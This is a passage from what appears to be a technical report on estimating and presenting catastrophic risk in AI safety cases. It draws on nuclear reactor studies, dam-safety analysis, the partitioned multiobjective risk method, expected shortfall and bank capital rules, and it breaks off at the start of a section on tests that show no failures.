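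When many inputs are uncertain, the analyst can use Monte Carlo propagation and calculate a whole curve on each run. Murray and colleagues left this extra layer of simulation out of their cybercrime models. The analyst then takes, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results at each size of loss to form a band. Each edge of the band usually joins points from different runs, so it doesn't represent any one account of how the system works.

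### Four reports on reactor safety

Reactor safety studies took 33 years to move from reporting a worst case to reporting an uncertainty range. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). The study considered the worst accident at a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, and estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC called a catastrophe extremely unlikely but had no calculation to support this.

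According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, a 1965 update raised the toll to 45,000 deaths, mainly because reactors had grown. The AEC then hired a consultancy to estimate the probability of a major accident from the short operating record. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports the consultancy's conclusion that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Experts whom the AEC polled for the 1957 study had favoured about 1 in a million per reactor-year, or one accident in 1,000 years for the same fleet. A reader of WASH-740 could therefore attach very different levels of risk to its death toll.

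The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year. Instead of describing a single accident, it plotted curves of how likely accidents of different severity were. The study traced how faults could combine to melt a reactor's core, multiplied the failure probabilities along each path and modelled where the radioactive material would go. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and found that most melts would cause no early deaths. The chance of 110 or more early deaths was 1 in 10 million, of 900 or more 1 in 100 million, and of 3,300 or more 1 in a billion. The study thus gave a probability for WASH-740's death toll, but it reported delayed cancers elsewhere.

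In 1975, WASH-1400 gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. Some inputs rested on only a few data points. The engineers had also examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty, although many of those lacked a device that made one type of core melt ten times less likely.

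Lewis and colleagues' harshest criticism concerned three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. The study's engineers made two models. If the rods fail independently, and each fails 1 time in 10,000, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affect all three, all three fail 1 time in a million. The study took the geometric mean of the two results, 1 in a billion. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues considered the lower figure absurd and the choice of the geometric mean arbitrary. With so little evidence, they would have reported bounds and no central estimate.

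They nevertheless defended the method, including its use of expert judgement, and called the study a substantial advance. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it to something as complex as a reactor and be confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a reply by the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., argued that WASH-1400's mean was most likely 12 times too high and found its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The consultancy and the committee disagreed about the level of risk but agreed that the uncertainty band was too narrow.

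In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the leak, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so its list of scenarios was more useful than its overall estimate. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation neglected both contributors.

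The NRC tried again with *Severe Accident Risks*, or NUREG-1150, which it completed in 1990 after two drafts and several peer reviews. Panels of experts gave distributions for the most uncertain inputs, and the analysts carried these through to the results. One of the five plants was Surry in Virginia, which WASH-1400 had also studied. The yearly chances of core damage there were:

| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
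|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults inside the plant | 1 in 147,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore laboratory's hazard estimate | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Earthquakes, electricity industry's hazard estimate | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 164,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC published both earthquake estimates instead of choosing between them. WASH-1400 had treated the risk from earthquakes as negligible, a judgement that Lewis and colleagues doubted. On the Livermore figures, the mean risk from earthquakes at Surry was three times the mean risk from all faults inside the plant.

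### The mean and the median

For earthquakes at Surry, the Livermore mean is eight times the median. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median. The further above the median it might be, the higher the mean, but the median stays the same. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is then about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, so the two averages are far apart, as they are for the experts' pooled estimates. If the uncertainty were spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the geometric mean would also be the median.

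For a single decision, such as whether to run this system for one year, the arithmetic mean is the right figure. Among 200 such decisions, each about a different system, about 100 would have a true chance of 1 in 100, which leads to about one catastrophe. The other 100 would add almost nothing. The mean is therefore one catastrophe in 200 decisions, and an insurer who charged for a risk of 1 in 10,000 would collect a fiftieth of what it paid out. Kaplan and Garrick likewise show that averaging the family of curves gives back the single curve of probabilities.

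People who distrust the result should dispute the weight on the high value. Cutting that weight from 50% to 1% still gives a mean of about 1 in 9,900. Reporting the median instead avoids the dispute by ignoring how large the high value is.

Understating the uncertainty therefore also understates the risk. If the distribution is lognormal and its 95th percentile is 5 times the median, as in WASH-1400, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the 95th percentile is 50 times the median, the mean is 17 times the median. According to Lewis and colleagues, some readers of WASH-1400 mistook its medians for means and so thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did.

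Some decisions require the whole distribution. A six-month test that could reveal whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million might be very valuable, but nobody could know that from a mean of 1 in 200. The distribution also matters when the risk is repeated. Over 100 years, a system with a known yearly chance of 1 in 200 has a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe. For the uncertain system, the figure is 32%, because there is an even chance that it is almost perfectly safe. If a developer runs 100 copies that share the same unknown chance, it should expect either about one catastrophe a year or practically none, although the average is one every two years.

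### Six levels of treatment

Few decisions justify an analysis as expensive as NUREG-1150. In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell sorted the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and asked when the more elaborate ones are worth their cost. The last column of the table below applies her levels to the decisions in a safety case.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Decisions it can support |
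|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | Removing it, if this costs little |
| 1 | The worst case | Accepting the system, if even that loss is tolerable |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound or reasonable worst case | Planning for emergencies, or screening out small risks |
| 3 | A best estimate, such as the average loss | Choosing between options whose losses are fairly predictable |
| 4 | One exceedance curve | Comparing a risk with a limit, or weighing it against benefits in a single decision |
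| 5 | A family of curves | Deciding whether to wait and learn more, repeating a decision, or settling a dispute between experts |

WASH-740 is at level 1 and NUREG-1150 at level 5, with WASH-1400 somewhere between levels 4 and 5. A higher level isn't always better. If a chemical plant can swap chlorine for a harmless substitute at no extra cost, it needs only level 0, and a family of curves would waste money. A developer who claims that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely needs at least level 4, because lower levels don't give the probability of a loss above a chosen size. If that probability depends mostly on judgement, as it will for most AI catastrophes, level 5 seems necessary. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a probability of 1 in 200 comes from long experience or from averaging two guesses.

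### Precision without evidence

Critics of probabilistic assessment say that it presents guesses as measurements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes two sister plants of the same design. Their risk studies first rated one 13 times as dangerous as the other, then only twice as dangerous after a recalculation. That revision is a problem for anyone who had used the figures to rank the plants. But at Surry the 95th percentile for faults inside the plant was 19 times the 5th, so a gap of 13 times between two central estimates might mean very little. Readers could have seen this if the estimates had been published with uncertainty bands, and the criticism applies mainly to figures published without them.

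The objection that some probabilities have no basis at all is harder to answer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to missing knowledge. There is little history to learn from, and developers can't fully explain how their models work. Kaplan and Garrick argued that with too few data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They thought that two rational people with the same evidence would arrive at the same family of curves. This seems too optimistic, given that estimates from human experts and a language model differed by more than a factor of ten even for ordinary ransomware. The people who choose the central estimate also judge how wide the uncertainty band should be, and in WASH-1400 they got the width wrong.

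Lewis and colleagues accept subjective probabilities from people with long experience of what is being estimated. Their example is racecourse odds, which match race results remarkably well over time. They are wary of subjective probabilities where nobody has any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, and want analysts to flag every result that depends on such a figure.

### Deciding with an interval

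An analyst who can't defend a distribution may still be able to defend an upper and a lower bound on the chance of failure. The system passes if both bounds are below the acceptance limit and fails if both are above it. The control rods would meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 whether their chance of failure was 1 in a trillion or 1 in a million, so an analyst would have no reason to argue about which mean to use.

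If the lower and upper bounds favor different decisions, the board needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a developer can release a medical model now or spend a year on its safeguards. The delay would lead to 3 deaths that the model could have prevented. Releasing now could cause an accident that kills 100,000 people, and the analysts will only put the chance of this between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from releasing now is therefore between 0.01 and 10 deaths.

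One rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, compares the options at their most pessimistic probabilities. Under this rule the board would delay, because 3 is less than 10. A more permissive rule discards an option only if another is better at every probability in the interval. It discards neither option here, so the board may choose either. A compromise is to take a weighted average of the two ends of the interval. The board should then release now only if it puts less than about 30% of the weight on the pessimistic end.

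The pessimistic rule shares a weakness with worst cases, because anyone who widens the interval can change the decision. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a deeper objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%, so someone who follows the pessimistic rule and considers the bets one at a time refuses both. But taking both wins $5 whether or not it rains, and anyone with a single probability for rain would accept at least one of them.

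Defenders of intervals reply that the person should judge the two bets together. This advice is reasonable but awkward for a regulator who reviews one safety case at a time. An analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting the probability at which the decision changes. In the medical example, that probability is 3 ÷ 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. The board can then ask its experts whether the true chance is above or below that figure, which may be easier than agreeing on a distribution.

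### What readers understand

An exceedance curve is of little use to a board that misreads it, even if the curve is correct. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine ways of drawing an uncertain quantity on people without technical training. Many could not find the best estimate when given only a cumulative curve, which is an exceedance curve turned upside down. They did better when the mean was marked. Logarithmic axes can also mislead readers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of deaths and asked in which of two periods more people had died. About 84% answered correctly with a linear axis and 41% with a logarithmic one. Neither experiment tested people who had been taught to read the graph, as board members could be.

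AI developers often use words to rate catastrophic risk, but readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

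Publishing definitions of probability phrases does not stop readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took both phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase. People also tend to give the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome is worse. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it does not distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from a risk of 1 in a billion.

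Readers can misunderstand numbers too. In a 1997 study of American women by Lisa Schwartz and colleagues, only about a fifth could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. This is a reason to use one format throughout a safety case, and perhaps to add the expected number of events in a familiar group, such as one a year among 1,000 similar systems.

Developers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The figures were about topics such as unemployment and migration, and people may react differently to a range of probabilities for a catastrophe.

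## Averaging over the worst outcomes: PMRM and expected shortfall

A board that can't easily read an exceedance curve still needs to know about the worst outcomes. One compromise is to split the curve into a few ranges and report an average for each. The partitioned multiobjective risk method (PMRM), which Eric Asbeck and Yacov Haimes published in 1984, does this and lists the averages beside the cost of each option. Haimes thought a single average hides disasters among minor mishaps. Researchers in finance separately developed expected shortfall, which is almost the same as PMRM's average for the worst range.

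### How PMRM works

Haimes describes the method in *Risk Assessment for the Prevention of Groundwater Contamination* for officials choosing how to keep pollutants out of groundwater. The steps are the same for any set of options.

The analyst first draws an exceedance curve for each option from a list of scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick do, and fits a smooth curve through its steps.

Next, the analyst cuts the probability axis at the same points for every option. Cuts at 0.9 and 0.999, for example, divide the outcomes into the mildest 90%, the next 9.9% and the worst 0.1%. The analyst then reads off the loss at each cut, which differs between options. The worst 0.1% of outcomes might begin at 100 deaths for one option and at 300 for another.

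For each range the analyst calculates a conditional expectation, which is the average loss given that the outcome falls in that range.

Average loss between cuts α and β: the average of q(u) over all u from α to β.

In the usual notation, f2 is the average for the frequent, mild outcomes, f3 the average for the middle range and f4 the average for the rare, severe outcomes. The overall expected loss stays in the comparison as f5, and f1 is the cost of the option. With the cuts above, the averages fit together like this:

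f5 = 0.9 × f2 + 0.099 × f3 + 0.001 × f4.

The board can drop any option that another option matches on every measure and beats on at least one. To choose among the rest, it has to accept a worse result on one measure to get a better result on another. The analyst therefore calculates trade-off rates, such as the extra cost of reducing f4 by one unit. Haimes leaves the decision-makers to judge which rate is acceptable.

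### A worked example

Suppose the yearly loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 death. Its quantiles have a simple formula, and so does the average beyond the upper cut:

q(u) = (1 − u)^(−1/a)

f4 = q(0.999) × a ÷ (a − 1), provided the exponent a is above 1.

With an exponent of 1.5, the worst 0.1% of outcomes begin at 100 deaths and f4 is three times that. With an exponent of 1.2, they begin at about 316 deaths and f4 is six times that.

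| Measure | Outcomes | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | Mildest 90% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| f3 | Next 9.9% | 11 | 22 |
| f4 | Worst 0.1% | 300 | about 1,900 |
| f5 | All | 3 | 6 |

Changing the exponent barely changes f2, doubles f3 and f5, and multiplies f4 by about six. A board that saw only f5 would know that the expected loss had doubled but not that most of the increase came from the worst 10% of outcomes. The worst 0.1% contributes a tenth of the expected loss before the change and nearly a third after it.

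Unfortunately, f4 is also the figure that depends most on the exponent, which describes the part of the distribution with the least data. With an exponent of 1.1, f4 would be about 5,900, and with an exponent of 1 or below it would be infinite.

### Dams that rarely fail

American engineers have traditionally judged high-hazard dams by the probable maximum flood, a worst-case estimate based on the heaviest rain that meteorologists think possible in the area. The estimates have changed as new data came in, and the standard offers no way to weigh safety against cost. Haimes and his colleagues therefore tried PMRM on dams in the 1980s. Karlsson and Haimes (1989), in *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events*, used it to compare the cost of structural changes with the safety they would add.

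The clearest case for looking at the tail separately comes from a simulation by critics of the method. In *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation*, a study for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Stedinger, Heath and Thompson (1996) compared three options for an earth dam modelled on one in the north-eastern United States.

| Option | Yearly chance that the dam fails | Expected deaths a year | Expected damage a year |
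|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam as it is | 1 in 43,000 | 1.47 | $25.1 million |
| Widen the spillway from 150 to 450 feet | 1 in 159,000 | 1.52 | $27.7 million |
| Raise the dam by 10 feet | 1 in 625,000 | 1.47 | $25.1 million |

Raising the dam makes failure about 14 times less likely, but expected losses stay the same to three significant figures because nearly all the expected deaths come from floods that kill fewer than three people, and a higher dam doesn't reduce those deaths. Widening the spillway also makes failure less likely, but it sends more water downstream in floods that the dam would have survived, so expected losses rise.

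Stedinger and colleagues repeated the simulation with a thicker-tailed distribution of rainfall, in which the once-in-a-million-years storm brings more than 50 inches of rain in a day instead of 24 inches. The existing dam became nine times as likely to fail, but expected deaths fell slightly, to 1.43, because the new distribution made moderate storms a little rarer. An engineer who looked only at expected deaths would have concluded that the thicker tail reduced the risk.

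### Where to cut

A tail average would have revealed the difference, but its value depends on where the tail begins. Stedinger and colleagues show this with a second, simpler dam. In its present state, the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would cause $70 million in damage. A proposed modification would widen the spillway and raise the dam, reducing the yearly chance of failure to 1 in 100,000. A failure would then cause $100 million in damage, however, because a higher dam holds back more water.

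The two sets of cuts below differ only in where the worst range begins. All figures are average damage in millions of dollars.

| Worst range begins at | Range of yearly probability | Existing dam | Modified dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More likely than 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 7.45 | 8.26 |
| | Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | More likely than 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
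| | 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | 8.02 | 8.32 |
| | Rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 70 | 100 |

With the first set of cuts, the modification makes the middle range slightly worse and the worst range much better, so the board has to weigh one against the other. With the second set, the modified dam is no better in any range, and a board that followed the method would reject it. The dams and their exceedance curves are the same in both halves of the table. When the worst range begins at 1 in 10,000, the modified dam fails in only a tenth of it, and the other nine-tenths are floods that cause about $14 million in damage. When the worst range begins at 1 in 100,000, the modified dam fails in all of it.

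Stedinger and colleagues think this is reason enough to question the method. Some of its developers had also noticed such reversals, and conceded in 1989 that choosing the cuts is "a somewhat arbitrary process". *Risk of Extreme Events in a Multiobjective Framework* (Haimes, Lambert and Li, 1992), a review of work on PMRM, lists the sensitivity of f4 to the cut among the main questions researchers had studied.

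The two dams' curves cross, as those of systems A and B do. When curves cross, any single figure for the tail can favour either option, so the reversal can also happen with measures other than PMRM. But a board might trust PMRM's ranges more than a single number, because they are presented as a fuller account of the risk. An analyst can reduce the danger by calculating f4 at several cuts, or by fixing the cut before seeing the results.

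A further objection is that comparing the modification's cost with the reduction in f4 can make it look like better value than it is. Suppose the modification costs $15 million and reduces f4 from $70 million to $23 million. Because f4 applies only in the worst one year in 10,000, the reduction lowers expected damage by $4,700 a year. The increase in middle-range damage adds about $8,000 a year, so the modification raises expected damage by about $3,300 a year overall. A board could still want it in order to make failure rarer, but it should know that it would be paying $15 million and accepting higher expected damage.

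Stedinger and colleagues would instead report the partial expected loss, which counts only losses above a chosen size and isn't divided by the probability of exceeding that size.

Partial expected loss: C(x) = the sum of y × P(L = y) over all losses y greater than x.

For losses above $50 million, this is $7,000 a year for the existing dam and $1,000 for the modified one. Above $70 million, it is zero for the existing dam and still $1,000 for the modified one. Plotting C(x) for every x shows where the two dams' curves cross, which the PMRM table can hide, and C(0) is the ordinary expected loss. The cutoff is now a size of loss, and most people find it more natural to ask how likely a $50 million flood is than how bad the worst year in 10,000 would be.

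This seems the better choice for a table that a board has to read. Emergency planners would still need f4, because they can't tell from a figure of $1,000 a year how large a disaster to prepare for.

Taking the conditional average over losses above a fixed threshold can make a system look safer when it has become more dangerous. If a system has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and no other way of killing more than 100, the average loss, given that more than 100 people die, is 1,000 deaths. Adding a separate 1% chance of killing 200 people lowers that average to 600.

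### How the tail's shape determines f4

A cut at 0.999 on yearly losses corresponds to what hydrologists call the 1,000-year event, a loss exceeded once in 1,000 years on average. In the statistical theory of extremes, the largest of many independent losses follows one of three patterns for most common distributions, depending on the tail. Type I covers thin tails such as the exponential's, type II covers heavy tails such as the Pareto's, and type III covers distributions with a hard upper limit. Karlsson and Haimes used this theory to derive formulas for the average damage from all floods at least as rare as the n-year flood.

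| Distribution of losses | Type | f4, worst 1 in 1,000 | f4, worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | III | 99.95 | 99.995 |
| Exponential with mean 10 | I | 79 | 102 |
| Pareto with exponent 1.5 | II | 300 | about 1,390 |

For the uniform distribution, f4 lies halfway between the loss at the cut and the upper limit, so moving the cut changes it little. For the exponential distribution, f4 is the loss at the cut plus 10. For the Pareto distribution, it is a fixed multiple of the loss at the cut and grows without limit as the cut moves outwards. Mitsiopoulos, Haimes and Li derived approximate formulas for all three types in *Approximating Catastrophic Risk Through Statistics of Extremes* (1991) and confirmed them on six standard distributions.

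The formulas save calculation, but the analyst still has to determine which type applies. When records are short, as they are for large floods, the analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, point out that every new assumption produces a new f4. According to Stedinger and colleagues, several dam studies, including one by Karlsson and Haimes, found that the choice of distribution can even change the ranking of the options.

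Mitsiopoulos and Haimes looked for results that hold whatever the distribution. A standard bound of this kind needs only the mean and the standard deviation:

f4 ≤ mean + standard deviation × √(α ÷ (1 − α)), where α is the upper cut.

If the mean is 2 deaths and the standard deviation is 10, the average over the worst 0.1% can't exceed about 318 deaths. A reviewer can use this bound to check a developer's f4 without accepting the developer's choice of curve. But the standard deviation itself depends on the tail. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less, it is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. The bound is most useful for losses with a known ceiling.

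### Decisions that come in stages

Safety decisions often come in sequence. For example, a developer tests a model, sees the result and then decides whether to release it. Analysts draw such problems as a decision tree and solve it backwards, a method called folding back. They find the best choice at each final decision, replace that decision with the expected loss of that choice, and repeat this one step earlier until they reach the start. Folding back works because the expected loss for the whole tree is the probability-weighted average of the expected losses on its branches.

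A tail average doesn't have this property. Suppose testing has a 50% chance of revealing a flaw, and a model without the flaw causes no loss. If the developer finds the flaw, it can patch the model, which leaves a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, or withdraw it and lose $60 million for certain. The board wants to minimise the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes.

| Viewpoint | Patch | Withdraw | Better option |
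|---|---|---|---|
| After finding the flaw | $100 million | $60 million | Withdraw |
| Before testing | $50 million | $60 million | Patch |

Once the developer has found the flaw, the worst 10% of outcomes from patching are all failures. Before testing, the probability of a failure after patching is only 5%, so half of the worst 10% consists of outcomes with no loss. Folding back would therefore choose withdrawal, even though patching has the lower tail average for the tree as a whole. This is awkward for a safety case that a board approves before testing and reviews afterwards, because the board could commit to a plan and then abandon it using the same measure, having learned nothing that the plan hadn't allowed for. After the flaw is found, the expected loss is $10 million for patching and $60 million for withdrawal. Before testing, both figures are half that, so the expected loss favours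 patching both times.

The analyst can always calculate the tail average of every complete plan and choose the lowest. But a tree with ten decisions and two options at each may have 1,024 plans. Two companion papers offer a shortcut. Frohwein and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 1. Severe Events*, deal with the average loss above a fixed size. It is a ratio:

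Average loss above x = C(x) ÷ P(L > x).

The ratio's numerator and denominator are each a probability-weighted average over the branches, so they can be folded back even though the ratio can't. The analyst carries them back through the tree as separate objectives, keeps every option that could still be part of the best plan, and divides only at the end. Frohwein and Lambert apply this method to a series of decisions about highway capacity.

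*Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events* (Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert, 2000) covers the PMRM case, in which the cut is a probability. The loss at the cut then changes with the plan, so the simple ratio no longer helps. The paper replaces the tail average with an approximation from the statistics of extremes, which again separates into two parts that the analyst can fold back. Its example is the clean-up of a contaminated site. For a safety case with a handful of decisions, checking every plan is probably easier and avoids the approximation, which assumes a smooth tail. The shortcut also leaves the conflict between the two viewpoints in the table, because it finds the best plan as seen from the start and the board may still regret that plan later.

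### From f4 to expected shortfall

If the distribution of losses is continuous, f4 and expected shortfall are identical at the same cut. They can differ when a single loss value has a substantial probability. For example, system A's 99% quantile is 10 deaths. The average of all its losses of 10 or more is 19.8 deaths, the average of all losses above 10 is 1,000, and the expected shortfall is 109. In a safety case, "the average loss beyond the 99% quantile" could mean any of these three figures. PMRM largely avoids the ambiguity by fitting a smooth curve first, although the smoothing is an assumption.

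The larger difference is that PMRM also keeps the averages for milder outcomes, the overall expectation and the cost, while expected shortfall is a single figure. The appeal of expected shortfall comes mainly from how it behaves when risks are added together.

### Coherence

In 1999 the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk, and called a measure that meets them coherent. If R(L) is the measured risk of a loss L, the conditions are:

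Monotonicity: if L₁ is never larger than L₂, then R(L₁) ≤ R(L₂).

Subadditivity: R(L₁ + L₂) ≤ R(L₁) + R(L₂).

Homogeneity: R(c × L) = c × R(L) for any positive number c.

Translation: R(L + c) = R(L) + c for any certain loss c.

The expected loss, the largest possible loss and expected shortfall are all coherent risk measures. Expected shortfall equals the expected loss when the average covers all outcomes, and it approaches the largest possible loss as the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged shrinks towards zero.

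Quantiles fail the second condition. If two independent systems each have a 4% chance of killing 100 people and are otherwise harmless, the 95% quantile is zero deaths for each system but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

The expected shortfall of each system over the worst 5% is 0.04 × 100 ÷ 0.05 = 80 deaths. For the pair, both systems fail with probability 0.16%, and outcomes with one failure make up the rest of the worst 5%:

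(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 103 deaths.

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160. If the systems shared a flaw and always failed together, the expected shortfall for the pair would be 160. A board that receives separate safety cases can therefore add their expected shortfalls to get an upper limit on the combined figure, even if nobody knows how the failures are linked. Adding the quantiles gives zero, which is not a valid upper limit.

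Adding up each model's probability of exceeding a fixed loss can also understate the combined risk. Suppose two models share a flaw that has a 1% chance of making both fail, and each failure kills 600 people. Neither model alone can kill 1,000, so each would meet any limit on the probability of 1,000 deaths, but together they have a 1% chance of killing 1,200.

Two of the conditions for coherence are open to objection when the risk is catastrophic. Subadditivity applies to losses that simply add up, but two AI systems might interact to cause harm that neither could cause alone, and the sum of their separate figures would then be too low. Homogeneity is more controversial. It implies that doubling every death toll exactly doubles the risk, and people who think one disaster with 200,000 deaths is more than twice as bad as one with 100,000 will reject that. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander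 Schied described a wider class of measures that drops this condition. A developer who chooses expected shortfall because it is coherent has taken a side on whether each additional death in a disaster counts for more than the one before.

### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had let banks base the capital they hold against trading losses on the 99% quantile since the 1990s. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, it proposed moving to expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes and adopted the change in 2016.

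The main reason was that a quantile ignores the size of any loss beyond it. Suppose a trading desk insures a bond and has a 0.8% chance of paying out $500 million. Its 99% quantile is zero, so the position appears to need no capital. Its expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% is 0.008 × 500 ÷ 0.025 = $160 million. Under the old rule, a trader could make a position look safer by exchanging moderate losses within the 99% quantile for much larger ones beyond it. A developer that has to meet a limit on a quantile has the same incentive.

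The Committee chose 97.5% because it keeps the requirement about the same when tails are thin. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. With heavier tails, the expected shortfall exceeds the quantile by more, about 10% for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 and 63% for one with an exponent of 1.5.

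A safety case shouldn't copy the 97.5% level. The four invented scenarios, which ranged from faulty medical advice to the release of a pathogen, have a combined probability of 2.451%, so all of them fall within the worst 2.5%. Expected shortfall at that level is just the expected loss of 2.56 deaths divided by 0.025, or about 102 deaths, so it adds no information beyond the expected loss. Over the worst 1% it is about 249 deaths, still almost 100 times the expected loss. Over the worst 0.1% it is about 2,320, and over the worst 0.001% it is 200,000, the death toll from the pathogen.

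The same holds for any system whose chance of causing harm is smaller than the chosen fraction. Expected shortfall is then a multiple of the expected loss, so it ranks systems in the same order and has the same problems with infinite or disputed death tolls. It adds information about a catastrophe only if the fraction is small enough to leave out some of the milder harms. A developer could report expected shortfall for several fractions, such as the worst 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, so that readers can see how quickly the average grows as the fraction shrinks.

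### Checking the figure against outcomes

Critics of the Basel change replied that expected shortfall is harder to check. Regulators backtest a bank's model by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. This is simple for a 99% quantile. Losses should exceed it on two or three days out of 250 trading days, and the Basel rules treat ten or more such days as strong evidence that the model is wrong.

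Expected shortfall also depends on the sizes of the losses, and a few rare ones can dominate the average. Suppose two models give the same daily 97.5% quantile, $10 million, but one gives an average loss beyond it of $15 million and the other $60 million. In ten years of 250 trading days each, about 62 losses should exceed the quantile. A single loss of $2.8 billion among them would account for the whole $45 million difference between the averages. In the nine years without that loss, the bank's record would look much the same whichever model was right.

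Expected shortfall also poses a theoretical problem for ranking forecasters. This is usually done with a scoring rule, a formula that penalises errors so that the true answer gets the best score on average. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such rule exists for expected shortfall on its own, although rules exist for means and quantiles. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely published workable backtests in 2014, after some people had concluded that none were possible. They argued that scoring rules are needed to rank rival models but not to test a single one. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later proved that expected shortfall can be scored if the forecaster also states the quantile. Under the Basel Committee's compromise, expected shortfall determines the capital, but regulators still backtest with quantiles.

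The critics' point is much weaker for AI catastrophes, because the quantile can't be checked either. A system should exceed its yearly 99% quantile about once a century, and no developer will run the same model for that long. A developer can check the mild end of the distribution by comparing f2 with recorded incidents. In the Pareto example, though, this comparison would reveal little about f4, because f2 is about 2 deaths a year whether f4 is 300 or 1,900.

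## Estimating catastrophes that have not happened

Recorded incidents are little help in estimating the tail, and most kinds of AI catastrophe have no recorded incidents at all. A developer can still test the system, extrapolate from the worst behaviour it observes, or argue from theory that the catastrophe won't happen. Each method can support probability estimates only down to a certain level, and safety cases often need lower ones.

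### Tests without a failure

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

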